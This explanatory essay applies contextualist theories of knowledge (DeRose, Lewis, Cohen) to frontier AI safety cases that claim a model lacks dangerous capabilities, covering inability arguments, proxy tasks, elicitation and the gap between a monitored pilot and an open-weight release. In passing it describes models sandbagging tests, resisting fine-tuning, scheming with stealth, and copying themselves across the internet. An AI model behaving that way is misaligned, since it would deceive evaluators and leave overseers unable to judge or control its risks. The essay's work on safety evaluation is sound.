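# Stakes and standards of knowledge in claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

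## Claims that a model lacks a capability, and how safety cases use them

A capability-absence claim is a statement that an AI model cannot do a specified dangerous thing, or cannot help someone do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a safety claim. X might be helping with a biological weapon, attacking computer systems, or escaping the developer's control. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it.

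The evidence is mostly that testers tried to get the model to do the dangerous thing, or something safe that resembles it, and the model failed. How much of this evidence people need before they can say they *know* the model cannot do it is partly a question about knowledge, and philosophers have long argued over whether the answer depends on what is at stake. According to contextualism, which the philosopher Keith DeRose has done much to develop, how strong a position someone must be in to count as knowing something depends on the situation of the person using the word "know". The sentence "The testers know the model cannot do this" might then be true in one meeting and false in another, even if the model and the tests are the same.

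### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that fixed design rules made developers think hard enough about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system has to meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In the paper's sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it before it goes to the decision-maker. The burden of proof lies with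 the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

AI companies are still learning to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins 2026) notes that safety cases now appear in leading developers' safety policies, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as an "aspirational north star".

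Capability thresholds are more established. They are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and to have safeguards in place during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" one. Many claims that a model lacks a capability therefore take the form "this model is below the threshold". According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must also explain why a system below the threshold is safe enough.

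Where the worry is a person misusing the model, the line usually concerns uplift: the gain in that person's ability to cause harm from using the model, compared with a stated baseline such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

so that a value of 1 means no gain. For a person who could not do the task at all unaided, the denominator is zero, and they treat the resulting infinite ratio as a warning flag in its own right. Developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are narrower than "any uplift". Most of them, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), concern non-expert users, help that enables reliable production and deployment of a weapon,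 and expert-level instruction whose effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A developer could truthfully report that a model is below such a threshold even if the model would be a great help to a trained chemist.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers try different prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, build software around the model that lets it work through a long task (scaffolding), or train it further. A null result is a test outcome in which the dangerous capability or effect did not appear. It takes an argument to get from a null result to a capability-absence claim, because the claim is about the model and not just the test. In studies with human participants, for instance, a small sample can easily miss a real gain. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who find no significant difference to also test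 whether the effect lies within bounds they set in advance.

### The inability argument, step by step

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). In a safety case, an inability argument relies only on the model's lack of capability, not on safeguards. It has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the developer has published the model and nobody restricts its use.

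First, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways that users or the AI system itself could cause an outcome the developer has declared unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues give the examples of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a detailed bioweapon recipe and a system that copies itself across the internet and makes money there until it has significant resources.

Trying out those routes would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not follow the route either. For the bioweapon route, the proxy might be scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For the self-copying system, it might be using a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Failure at the proxy is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability only if following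 the route requires the ability to do the proxy. If the proxy is harder than the route, or merely different from it, a model that fails the proxy may still be able to follow the route.

The model then has to fail under conditions that favour success. A demonstration is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The failure therefore has to persist after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task itself. Red-teamers carry out the proxy task, record what they did, and train the model on the recordings. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered this supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for inability arguments. They gave less weight to a failure after reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour but does not directly push the model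 to explore intelligently.

Fine-tuning can fail too, so the developer must also argue that the elicitation was adequate. The model might be able to do the task by a method missing from the human demonstrations. The optimisation might go wrong, the demonstrations might be too few or too alike, and a sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning works, although much of the argument depends on it.

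The inability also has to last for as long as the safety case applies. A system that keeps learning might pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, and if the developer has published the model, other people can train it towards the dangerous task. Developers can monitor the model's capabilities after release or forecast them from trends in training compute, but monitoring works only if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay secure.

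A further claim is that the red team is sufficiently competitive with real attackers at finding routes to harm. No red team thinks of everything, and none is likely to find the best scaffolding for a given task. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose a margin of safety, in which testers also give the model easier versions of the task and show that it falls well short of the dangerous level. Later improvements in technique are then unlikely to close the gap.

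They rate such tests as potentially strong evidence that scales poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. At least one company can no longer argue that all its models lack dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

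### The cyber template and the problem of confidence

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, developers already make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute, a government body, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to write out the argument for cyberattacks. The full version is in Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It moves from an overall objective to risk models, then to proxy tasks, and finally to an evaluation. A risk model names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with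 those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.

In the template's example, "cannot uplift" means that the AI system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a higher tier of attacker, beginning with the "cybersecurity apprentice". With a different user or comparison, it would be a different claim. The meaning of "the model cannot do X" depends on its claim parameters: the user, the baseline, the modifications that users may make to the model, their budget, the period, and the success rate that would count as being able to do X. These parameters also affect how thoroughly testers must try to elicit the capability. Goemans and colleagues allow that limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. Sophisticated attackers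 call for a more thorough effort, which in the most demanding case means repeated rounds of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further work brings diminishing returns.

Even a careful test can support a narrow claim much better than the claim on which a decision depends. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims at odds with its developer's intentions). They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the results moderately confirmed that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment.

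The template's claims are binary, but Goemans and colleagues expect developers' confidence in them to vary. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a small fragment of the cyber argument. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A full safety case has many more components. Barrett, Fox and colleagues add that the required confidence must rise with the harm a mistake could do. Engineering standards for aircraft software and car electronics set how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI developers had no such standards when the paper was written, and had to work out for themselves how much assurance was enough.

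The AI Security Institute presents its template with a warning that confidence in the inability argument should fall as test results approach a threshold. Once a model is nearly competent at a task, it becomes pressing to know whether the tests track the real capability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging. These doubts hardly matter while the model is far from competent. More capable systems will need further arguments, for example about safeguards against misuse. The warning concerns how good the evidence is, which is separate from how good it needs to be. The required standard can change even if the test results stay the same.

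### One test result, two decisions

Evidence gathered for one decision is easily reused for another. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They used DeepMind's scheming case, which concerned DeepMind's own internal use, as a possible part of the company's argument. The next example is simpler and also invented.

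A developer's testers give a model a proxy task that stands for a necessary step on a route to serious harm. They make 300 independent attempts to get the model through it, and the model fails all 300. (What success rates such a run can rule out is a statistical question, and everyone in the example agrees on the answer.)

The developer first cites the result to support a small pilot. A limited group of users works with the model on the developer's servers, staff monitor their activity, and the developer can withdraw access at any time. The pilot team writes in its file, "We know it cannot do this."

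Later the developer considers publishing the model's weights. Anyone could then copy, fine-tune and share the model, and the developer could not recall it. Goemans and colleagues note that a safety case for this kind of release may therefore need more foresight. The release file includes the same 300 failures and the pilot team's sentence about them. The release reviewer reads the sentence and replies that the team does not know this to be true.

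The pilot team and the reviewer have the same evidence, since nobody has rerun the test, found a flaw in it or seen the model succeed. If one of them is wrong, which one depends on whether 300 failures of this kind are enough for knowledge. If they are, the reviewer is being too strict. If they are not, the pilot team never knew what it said it knew, though running the pilot may still have been sensible.

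Or perhaps they mean different things. The pilot team may have been talking about its own users and the model as it stood, while the reviewer has in mind anyone with a copy and the money to fine-tune it. They may also agree on every parameter of the claim about the model, but the reviewer may hold "know" to a higher standard than the team does. In that case, what they both say could be true.

Or the developer and the reviewer may disagree only about what to do, and "you do not know that" may be the reviewer's way of saying that nobody should publish the weights on this evidence. What the developer should do with the sentence in the file depends on the kind of disagreement. If the sentence is false, the developer should remove it. If it is ambiguous, defining its terms may be enough. If the dispute is about action, rewording the sentence won't settle it, because somebody still has to say what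 evidence a release requires.

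## DeRose's account of knowledge and the set of relevant worlds

On DeRose's view, the pilot team and the release reviewer could both be right. He first argued for contextualism with a pair of stories about a bank, in which the stakes differ. Three years later he added a theory of what a higher standard for knowledge requires, and that theory is mostly not about stakes.

### The bank cases

*Contextualism and Knowledge Attributions* (1992) gives an example in which DeRose and his wife are driving home on a Friday afternoon with pay cheques to deposit and see long queues at the bank. Nothing much depends on depositing the cheques that day, so he suggests coming back on Saturday morning. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. He answers that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and it stayed open until noon.

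In the other version, the couple have just written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless they deposit their pay cheques before Monday. His wife reminds him of this, adds that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. He is as confident as before, but he replies that he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

In both stories, the bank will be open on Saturday and he has the same evidence, a single visit. DeRose holds that he speaks truly both times.

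Stewart Cohen, another contextualist, uses a similar case in which the two speakers are different people. Mary and John are at Los Angeles airport and need to meet a business contact in Chicago. They overhear a passenger, Smith, say that he knows the flight stops there, because his itinerary lists the stop. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint or be out of date. She and John agree that Smith doesn't really know, and they go to ask the airline. The release reviewer is in much the same position as Mary and John, because the reviewer is relying on someone else's claim to know and has more to lose if it is wrong.

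The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) sets out the argument for contextualism from such cases. If Smith's claim is false, many everyday claims to knowledge are false too, since people constantly rely on evidence no better than an itinerary. If Mary and John's denial is false, they ought to say that Smith knows about the stop but that they still need to check, which Cohen finds hard to make sense of. On a contextualist view, both Smith's claim and Mary and John's denial can be true. This also fits what DeRose calls "the presumption that what is properly said is true".

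However, the speakers in each pair differ both in what is at stake and in whether a possible error has been mentioned. In the high-stakes bank story, a cheque could bounce, and DeRose's wife also mentions that the bank may have changed its hours. Mary has an important meeting, and she also mentions misprints. Someone could accept every verdict in these stories and attribute the difference to the mention of error alone. Experimenters have since tried to separate the two factors, and invariantists, who hold that the standard for "knows" stays fixed, explain the replies in other ways.

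### Closeness, strength and the sphere

The bank cases suggest that a standard can rise, but they don't show what it measures. DeRose proposed a measure in *Solving the Skeptical Problem* (1995), using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the more it resembles the actual world, the closer it is. A world where the bank shortened its hours last week is much closer than one where banks never existed.

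DeRose uses this distance to define how strong someone's epistemic position is. The further out from the actual world a person's belief about a proposition p keeps matching the facts, the stronger their position. Suppose one customer visited the bank two weeks ago and another telephoned this morning. In a world where the bank changed its hours last week, the visitor would be wrong about Saturday and the caller would be right. The caller is therefore in a stronger position, even though both are right about the actual world.

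The context in which someone uses the word "know" determines how far the match must extend. DeRose pictures a sphere of worlds centred on the actual one. These are the relevant worlds, the possible situations in which a belief must match the facts to count as knowledge at a given standard, and the sphere grows when the standard rises. The philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann, in *Contextualism, Safety and Epistemic Relevance*, condenses the account into a single condition, which in slightly adapted wording is:

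(D) S satisfies "knows p" in context C if and only if, in every world in C's sphere of relevant worlds, S's belief about whether p is true matches the facts.

C is the context of the person using the word "knows", who may not be S. In the airport case, S is Smith and C is Mary and John's conversation. The condition doesn't need a separate clause requiring p to be true, because every sphere is centred on the actual world, where a false belief doesn't match the facts.

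"Matches the facts" has a weaker and a stronger reading, which Blome-Tillmann writes as follows:

(M) S's belief matches the facts in world w if and only if: if S believes p in w, then p is true in w.

(M*) S's belief matches the facts in w if and only if: if S believes p in w, then p is true in w, and if S believes not-p in w, then p is false in w.

DeRose's phrase "as to whether p" suggests the stronger reading. McKenna, in *The Disappearance of Ignorance*, calls a belief that meets such a condition "doubly safe" and gives the example of Catriona, who often takes drugs that make her stop believing that she has hands. She never believes that she has hands when she doesn't, so her belief passes the weaker test. McKenna counts it as failing the double test, because in many nearby worlds she has hands and doesn't believe it. The double test is stricter even than (M*), under which only worlds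 where she believes that she has no hands count against her.

Testers who believe that a model cannot do X might easily have missed a capability that the model has. They might also have reported a capability that it lacks, perhaps because a scoring script counted a failed attempt as a success. Under (M), only the first mistake threatens their knowledge, while under (M*) both do. A reviewer worried about serious harm has much more reason to care about the missed capability.

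### The Rule of Sensitivity

DeRose designed the 1995 theory to answer an old sceptical argument about a brain in a vat of nutrients, stimulated so that it has exactly the experiences you are having now. You don't seem to know that you aren't such a brain, since everything would seem the same if you were. But if you don't know that, you don't seem to know that you have hands, because a brain in a vat has none. Both premises are plausible, and they lead to the incredible conclusion that you don't know you have hands.

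His answer depends on what he calls the Rule of Sensitivity. When somebody asserts that S knows or doesn't know that p, the sphere of relevant worlds grows, if necessary, until it includes the nearest worlds in which p is false.

In ordinary conversation the sphere is small and contains no worlds where you are a brain in a vat. Your beliefs that you have hands and that you are not a brain in a vat match the facts throughout the sphere, so you count as knowing both. When a sceptic says, "You don't know that you're not a brain in a vat," the sphere expands to include the nearest worlds where you are one. In those worlds you still believe that you are not, and you are wrong, so the sceptic has spoken truly. You are also wrong in those worlds about having hands, so you can no longer truly say "I know that I have hands."

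On DeRose's account, you know that you have hands only if you also know that you are not a brain in a vat, however large the sphere of relevant worlds is. DeRose wanted to keep this link, which is an instance of closure, the principle that someone who knows p, and knows that p entails q, also knows q. He explains why the skeptical argument persuades people and why it doesn't threaten their everyday claims to know things. He gives a rule for how the sphere expands but, as Blome-Tillmann notes, none for how it shrinks again.

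An assertion about knowledge triggers this rule, whatever the stakes. A common summary of DeRose, that higher stakes enlarge the set of relevant worlds, conflates the rule with the bank cases. In both cases he says whether he knows that the bank will be open, so the rule sets the same minimum, a sphere that reaches the nearest world where the bank is closed. If the standard is higher in the high-stakes case, something other than the rule has raised it. DeRose lists speakers' practical interests among the things that set the standard, along with their intentions and the purpose of the conversation, but the rule does not relate the size of a loss to the size of the sphere. Support for the claim that practical interests affect the standard therefore has to come from the bank cases and others like them.

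The rule causes difficulty even for the low-stakes story. The nearest world where the bank is closed on Saturday may be one where it changed its hours last week. In that world DeRose would still believe that it was going to be open, so applying the rule strictly would make his low-stakes "I know" false. His 1995 wording, which McKenna quotes, says that standards "tend to be raised". This allows exceptions, but it also makes the rule less informative, because nobody can say in advance when it will apply.

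The rule sets a minimum standard for the pilot team, even though its decision has little at stake. When the team writes "We know it cannot do this", it makes relevant the nearest worlds in which the model *can* do it. The team knows only if its tests would have shown the capability in those worlds. Higher stakes could require the tests to work in more distant worlds too, where the capability is harder to bring out.

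### What changes when the standard changes

According to contextualism, the same sentence claiming knowledge can express different propositions depending on how much is at stake. Similarly, "It is raining" can be true in London and false in Cairo at the same moment because the speakers are talking about different places, and no single proposition has changed its truth value. People often describe contextualism as the view that a claim to knowledge can go from true to false when more depends on it. This is misleading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some contextualists have put it that way themselves.

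"I know that the bank will be open" works in the same way. In the low-stakes story, DeRose says roughly that his belief matches the facts across a small sphere of worlds. That claim is true, and would still be true if he then remembered an important cheque. In the high-stakes story, the same words would mean that his belief matches the facts across a large sphere, which was false all along. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, DeRose writes that the *truth conditions* of such sentences vary, and that what varies is "the epistemic standards that S must meet", where S is the person said to know.

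The proposition that the bank will be open on Saturday doesn't depend on the standard for knowledge, and neither does "The model cannot do X" once the claim parameters are fixed. DeRose's theory gives no reason to think that a model gains or loses a capability when a decision becomes more important.

The distinction affects what people may say once the standard for knowledge has gone up. The philosopher Palle Yourgrau imagined a visitor at a zoo who says that an animal is a zebra, admits to being unable to rule out a cleverly painted mule, and then claims to have known that it was a zebra before the question came up, but no longer to know it. Yourgrau objected that contextualism permits this strange speech. DeRose replied that it doesn't, because the higher standard applies to "knew" as much as to "know", so the visitor should admit to not having known. The visitor may still say that "I know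 it is a zebra" would have expressed a truth a minute ago, but would now express a more demanding claim that is false.

Nikola Kompa points out that the visitor could then also admit to not knowing that the animal is a zebra, but maintain that a claim to know it would have been true a minute earlier. Kompa calls this an unpleasant consequence. Contextualists can answer that it sounds odd because speakers don't fully notice that "know" depends on context. They explain in the same way why the sceptical argument seems to refute everyday claims, so their view already implies that people are mistaken about a word they use all the time.

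### Safe and sensitive beliefs

Despite its name, the Rule of Sensitivity belongs to a theory built on a different property of beliefs. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. It is a safe belief if it could not easily have been false. Writing Bp for "S believes p" and □→ for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...", the two conditions are:

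Sensitive belief: ¬p □→ ¬Bp

Safe belief: Bp □→ p

Sensitivity and safety look like contrapositives of each other. An ordinary "if ... then" statement is equivalent to its contrapositive, but a conditional about what would have happened need not be. A belief that p is sensitive if you would not hold it in the nearest worlds where p is false, however far away they are. It is safe if there is no world near the actual one where you believe p falsely. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is safe, assuming that no nearby world contains such vats, but it isn't sensitive, because you would still hold it if you were a brain in a vat.

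Robert Nozick made sensitivity a condition on all knowledge, holding fixed the method the person used to form the belief. On his account, people know they have hands but never know that they are not handless brains in vats. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains, this forced him to deny that closure always holds. Ernest Sosa instead required that the belief be safe, which lets people know both things.

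Like Sosa, DeRose requires safe belief. Sosa's condition covers nearby worlds whoever is speaking, whereas DeRose's covers as many worlds as the speaker's context makes relevant. In 1995 DeRose described his account as a better way to incorporate the notion of sensitivity, which Blome-Tillmann considers a misdescription that DeRose later corrected. For DeRose, an insensitive belief can count as knowledge as long as the relevant worlds don't include those where the belief is wrong. Sensitivity matters only because DeRose's rule expands the set of relevant worlds just far enough to include worlds where an insensitive belief is wrong.

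A belief can be safe without being based on evidence. No nearby version of a program that sorts photographs of leaves could help anyone build a biological weapon, so the belief that the program cannot do this is safe even if no one has tested it. DeRose saw the same problem with the belief that one is not a brain in a vat. According to McKenna, DeRose's 2017 book *The Appearance of Ignorance* treats that belief as safe only in an empty sense, which does not explain how people know it. DeRose therefore adds that a person must have no good reason to think otherwise. This condition draws on epistemic conservatism, roughly the view that people may believe what seems true to them unless they have good reason not to.

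A safety case has to deal with both properties. Clymer and colleagues proposed a margin of safety, in which the model fails even at easier versions of the task. This is evidence that the model is far from having the capability, and if it is, the belief that it lacks the capability could not easily have been false. Good elicitation helps with sensitivity, because testers are then more likely to have seen the capability if the model had it. A developer's belief could have either property without the other. The model might be far from being able to do a task that nobody has tested properly, or testers might correctly find that it falls just short.

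Cogburn and Roland, in *Strong, Therefore Sensitive*, question whether strength and sensitivity are as independent as DeRose needs them to be. DeRose says that you know in ordinary contexts that you are not a brain in a vat because your position with respect to that claim is strong, and that you seem not to know it because your belief is insensitive. Cogburn and Roland argue that, under some well-motivated conditions, the denial of a sceptical hypothesis is strong only if it is sensitive. DeRose could not then use strength to explain the knowledge and insensitivity to explain the doubt. They also consider a natural defence of DeRose and find that it seems equally available to his main rival, the sensitivity theorist.

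### Lewis and Cohen

Other contextualists do not use a sphere of worlds. On David Lewis's account, S knows p if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that the people talking are properly ignoring. Lewis gives a list of rules for what they may properly ignore. Under his Rule of Attention, they cannot be ignoring a possibility that they are attending to, so mentioning one is enough to make it relevant. A possibility can become relevant in this way even if some possibilities closer to the actual world do not.

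Under the Rule of Attention, anyone can easily take away knowledge by mentioning a strange possibility. Blome-Tillmann later replaced it with a Rule of Presupposition, under which a possibility must count if it is compatible with what the speakers presuppose, meaning what they are disposed to treat as common ground when they talk. Under this rule, a reviewer who idly wonders whether a model is faking every failure does not necessarily change the standard. But if the others in the meeting stop taking for granted that the model is trying its best, the evidence has to eliminate the possibility of sandbagging.

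In Cohen's version, justification comes in degrees, and the context determines how much a person needs in order to know. The person's reasons must be good enough to rule out the possibilities of error that are salient, or prominent in the conversation. Mary makes the possibility of a misprint salient, and the itinerary itself is a poor reason to rule it out.

Cohen and DeRose can disagree about the same test. Suppose a proxy task happens to track a dangerous capability very well, but nobody has checked this. On DeRose's account, the testers could still count as knowing that the model lacks the capability, because their belief might match the facts throughout a large sphere of worlds. On Cohen's account they might not, because they have no good reason to trust the proxy. Safety cases are closer to Cohen's account in this respect, since the developer has to write down an argument that somebody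 else can check.

### Zebras and the speed of light

Blome-Tillmann's main objection to DeRose is that a single sphere includes too many worlds. He imagines two friends, Vladimir and Gogo, standing in front of the zebra pen at an ordinary zoo. Gogo asks whether it is true that nothing can travel faster than light. Vladimir says it is, and Gogo says, "I didn't know that." After a silence Gogo adds, "I know that that's a zebra!", and he seems obviously right.

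On DeRose's account, he is wrong. Gogo's remark about light expands the sphere to the nearest world in which something can travel faster than light. That world is presumably far away, because its laws of nature are different. The expanded sphere also contains every nearer world, including one in which the zoo has painted some mules to look like zebras. In that world, Gogo would falsely believe that he was looking at zebras. By condition (D), then, he doesn't know that the animal in front of him is a zebra.

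Gogo also loses much of his other knowledge. Worlds where he is a brain in a vat can have the same laws of nature as ours, so Blome-Tillmann argues that they are probably nearer than the faster-than-light world. Worlds where he is dreaming about a zoo are nearer still. So after one remark about physics, Gogo no longer knows that he has hands or that he is at the zoo with Vladimir.

One could reply that Gogo's sentence about the zebra brings the standard back down. But then "Gogo knows both that nothing travels faster than light and that the animals are zebras" would have to be false, because both claims are in one sentence, and Blome-Tillmann finds that absurd. Another reply is that "close" has a special meaning in the theory, on which the faster-than-light world is close to ours in that conversation and the world with painted mules is not. For this to work every time, the close worlds would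 have to be exactly the relevant ones. But the rule was supposed to explain which worlds are relevant, and it cannot do that if "close" just means "relevant".

The example doesn't depend on physics either. Lewis thought a world with small violations of natural law might still be quite close to ours. For readers who agree, Blome-Tillmann offers a substitute in which Gogo says he knows, or doesn't know, that nobody can freeze objects by blowing on them while thinking of a white bear.

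Much of the objection still applies if stakes, rather than assertions, enlarge the sphere of relevant worlds. If an important cheque enlarges a single sphere for the whole conversation, it also raises the standard for everything else the couple might say they know, including things unrelated to the bank. Blome-Tillmann extends his conclusion to subject-sensitive invariantists, who tie the standard to the situation of the person whose knowledge is in question, if they too explain the standard with a single sphere.

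### One sphere for each proposition

Cohen suggested a repair to Blome-Tillmann, in which each proposition has its own sphere. Asserting that someone does or doesn't know p would then enlarge the spheres only for propositions that entail p, including p itself. "That's a zebra" doesn't entail anything about the speed of light, so its sphere stays small and Gogo knows he is looking at a zebra. But "I have hands" entails "I am not a handless brain in a vat", so the sceptic can still raise the standard for knowing that I have hands.

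Blome-Tillmann argues that the repaired account fails on either reading of "matches". On the weaker reading, (M), any belief in a necessary truth counts as knowledge. A mathematical theorem is true in every world, so someone who believes it on a whim never believes it falsely. This reading also gives the wrong answer in a well-known case from Gilbert Harman. A woman reads a true report of an assassination and by luck misses the false denials that everyone around her has heard. She would not easily have believed something false, but many philosophers think she doesn't know that the assassination happened.

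The stronger reading, (M*), deals with both problems but creates another. When Gogo says "I know that nothing can travel faster than light", he extends that proposition's sphere far enough to include worlds where something can. A sphere that large also includes a world where nothing can travel faster than light, but Gogo misunderstood his physics teacher and believes that something can. His belief doesn't match the facts in that world, so his claim to know is false. The same would be true of anyone who made the claim, so nobody could ever truly claim to know this piece of physics.

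The repair also permits some bizarre speeches. Having feet entails that you are not a brain in a vat with hands but no other body parts, while having hands doesn't. Someone who has just said "I don't know that I'm not a brain in a vat with hands" could therefore truthfully add that they don't know they have feet, legs, a nose or ears, but do know they have hands.

Blome-Tillmann argues that the relevant worlds in the zoo conversation don't form a single sphere. They consist of the worlds very near the actual one and a separate group around the nearest world where something travels faster than light. The worlds with painted mules lie between these two groups, so they aren't relevant. Lewis can allow for this gap because his rules pick out possibilities without measuring their distance from the actual world, and Cohen doesn't define the standard by worlds. The objection is therefore serious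 for DeRose's way of measuring a standard, but it doesn't settle whether standards shift.

### A safety case with biological, cyber and autonomy claims

Many safety cases have to make several claims together about capabilities a model lacks, so Gogo's problem applies to them. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot give novices dangerous help with biological weapons, cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and cannot copy itself and survive on its own. The distances below are invented and in arbitrary units, and a larger number means a world less like the actual one.

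| Claim | Nearest world where the model has the capability | Nearest world where it has the capability and the tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous cyber capability | 1 | 2 |
| No dangerous biological capability | 2 | 3 |
| No dangerous autonomy | 5 | 6 |

Each belief is sensitive, because the tests would have revealed the capability in the nearest world where the model has it. If the developer wrote three files in separate contexts, the Rule of Sensitivity would expand the sphere to 1 for the cyber claim, 2 for the biological claim and 5 for the autonomy claim. On the weaker reading of "matches", the developer would know all three.

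If the developer puts all three claims in one file, and the file counts as a single context, the sphere expands to 5 for all of them. It now includes worlds at distance 2 where the tests miss a cyber capability and worlds at distance 3 where they miss a biological one. The developer still knows that the model lacks dangerous autonomy but no longer knows that it lacks the other two capabilities. Deleting the autonomy claim would shrink the sphere to 2 and restore the developer's knowledge of the biological claim. To know the cyber claim again, the developer would have to delete the biological claim as well. A sensible reviewer would reject a rule under which deleting one claim from a file restores knowledge of another.

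With one sphere per proposition, the developer again knows each claim separately. But a safety case usually needs the combined claim that the model has none of these capabilities. The combined claim entails the autonomy claim, so its sphere also expands to 5. That sphere includes a world at distance 2 where the model can carry out cyberattacks but the developer has missed this and still believes the combined claim. The developer would therefore know each of the three claims but not the combined claim, even though combining them requires no new evidence about the model.

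The stronger reading makes the problem worse. A sphere that extends to distance 5 probably includes a world where a faulty test leads the developer to believe that the model can copy itself when it can't. Under (M*), that false alarm is enough to prevent the developer from knowing that the model lacks dangerous autonomy. The further the model is from a capability, the larger the sphere and the more false alarms of this kind it can include, so the claims with the widest safety margins would be among the hardest to know.

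A developer can avoid these results by listing, for each claim, the possibilities that the evidence has to exclude, as Lewis's approach would allow, instead of setting one distance for the whole file. The list might contain the nearest way the model could have each of the three capabilities. The tests would have caught all of those, so the developer could know the three claims and their combination. If the reviewer then added a cyber capability that appears only after heavy fine-tuning, and the tests would have missed it, the developer would no longer know the cyber claim or the combined claim, but would still know the biological and autonomy claims.

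## Which claims change when the stakes rise

DeRose's theory is about sentences that contain the word "know". The pilot team wrote one of those, "We know it cannot do this", but a safety file also contains plain statements about the model and decisions about what to do with it. It is easy to run four statements together:

1. The model cannot do X.
2. We know that it cannot do X.
3. We may properly assert that it cannot do X.
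4. We may act as if it cannot do X.

If nobody has tested the model, the first statement may be true and the other three false. The fourth may be true for a small, closely monitored pilot even if the model has an ability that nobody has noticed. A reviewer can reject the fourth statement for a public release without making any claim about what the model can do.

### "Can" and the facts that speakers hold fixed

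The word "can" depends on context too, for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In 1976 David Lewis wrote that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he could, because he had the right kind of larynx and nervous system. He then told readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because he had never learned Finnish and so couldn't speak it.

Lewis held that he could truly say both that he can speak Finnish and that he can't, depending on the context. As *Contextualism and Ability* states his principle, "S can do A" is true in a context if S's doing A is compatible with the facts that matter in that context. He can speak Finnish if only his anatomy matters, but not if his lack of training matters too.

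The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, built a general account of such words on the same idea. "Must" means that something follows from a set of premises, and "can" means that it is compatible with them. Writing F for the facts that the speakers hold fixed:

"M can do X", relative to F: M's doing X is compatible with F.

"M cannot do X", relative to F: F rules out M's doing X.

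Adding facts to F can remove abilities but can't create them, so the more the speakers hold fixed, the easier it is for "cannot" to be true. The pilot team can hold fixed the restrictions on its users, but those restrictions no longer apply once the developer publishes the weights. "The model cannot do X" could therefore be true in the pilot file and false in the release file, even though the model and the meaning of "know" stay the same.

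We can hold too many facts fixed. If F includes the fact that nobody will get the model to do X during the pilot, it follows that nobody can, which is absurd. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, gives the example of a president whom nobody will kill next year. Plenty of people may have the means and the opportunity, so "nobody will" doesn't imply "nobody can". Similarly, a pilot that ends without an incident provides some evidence about what the model can do, but the absence of incidents doesn't make the model unable to do X.

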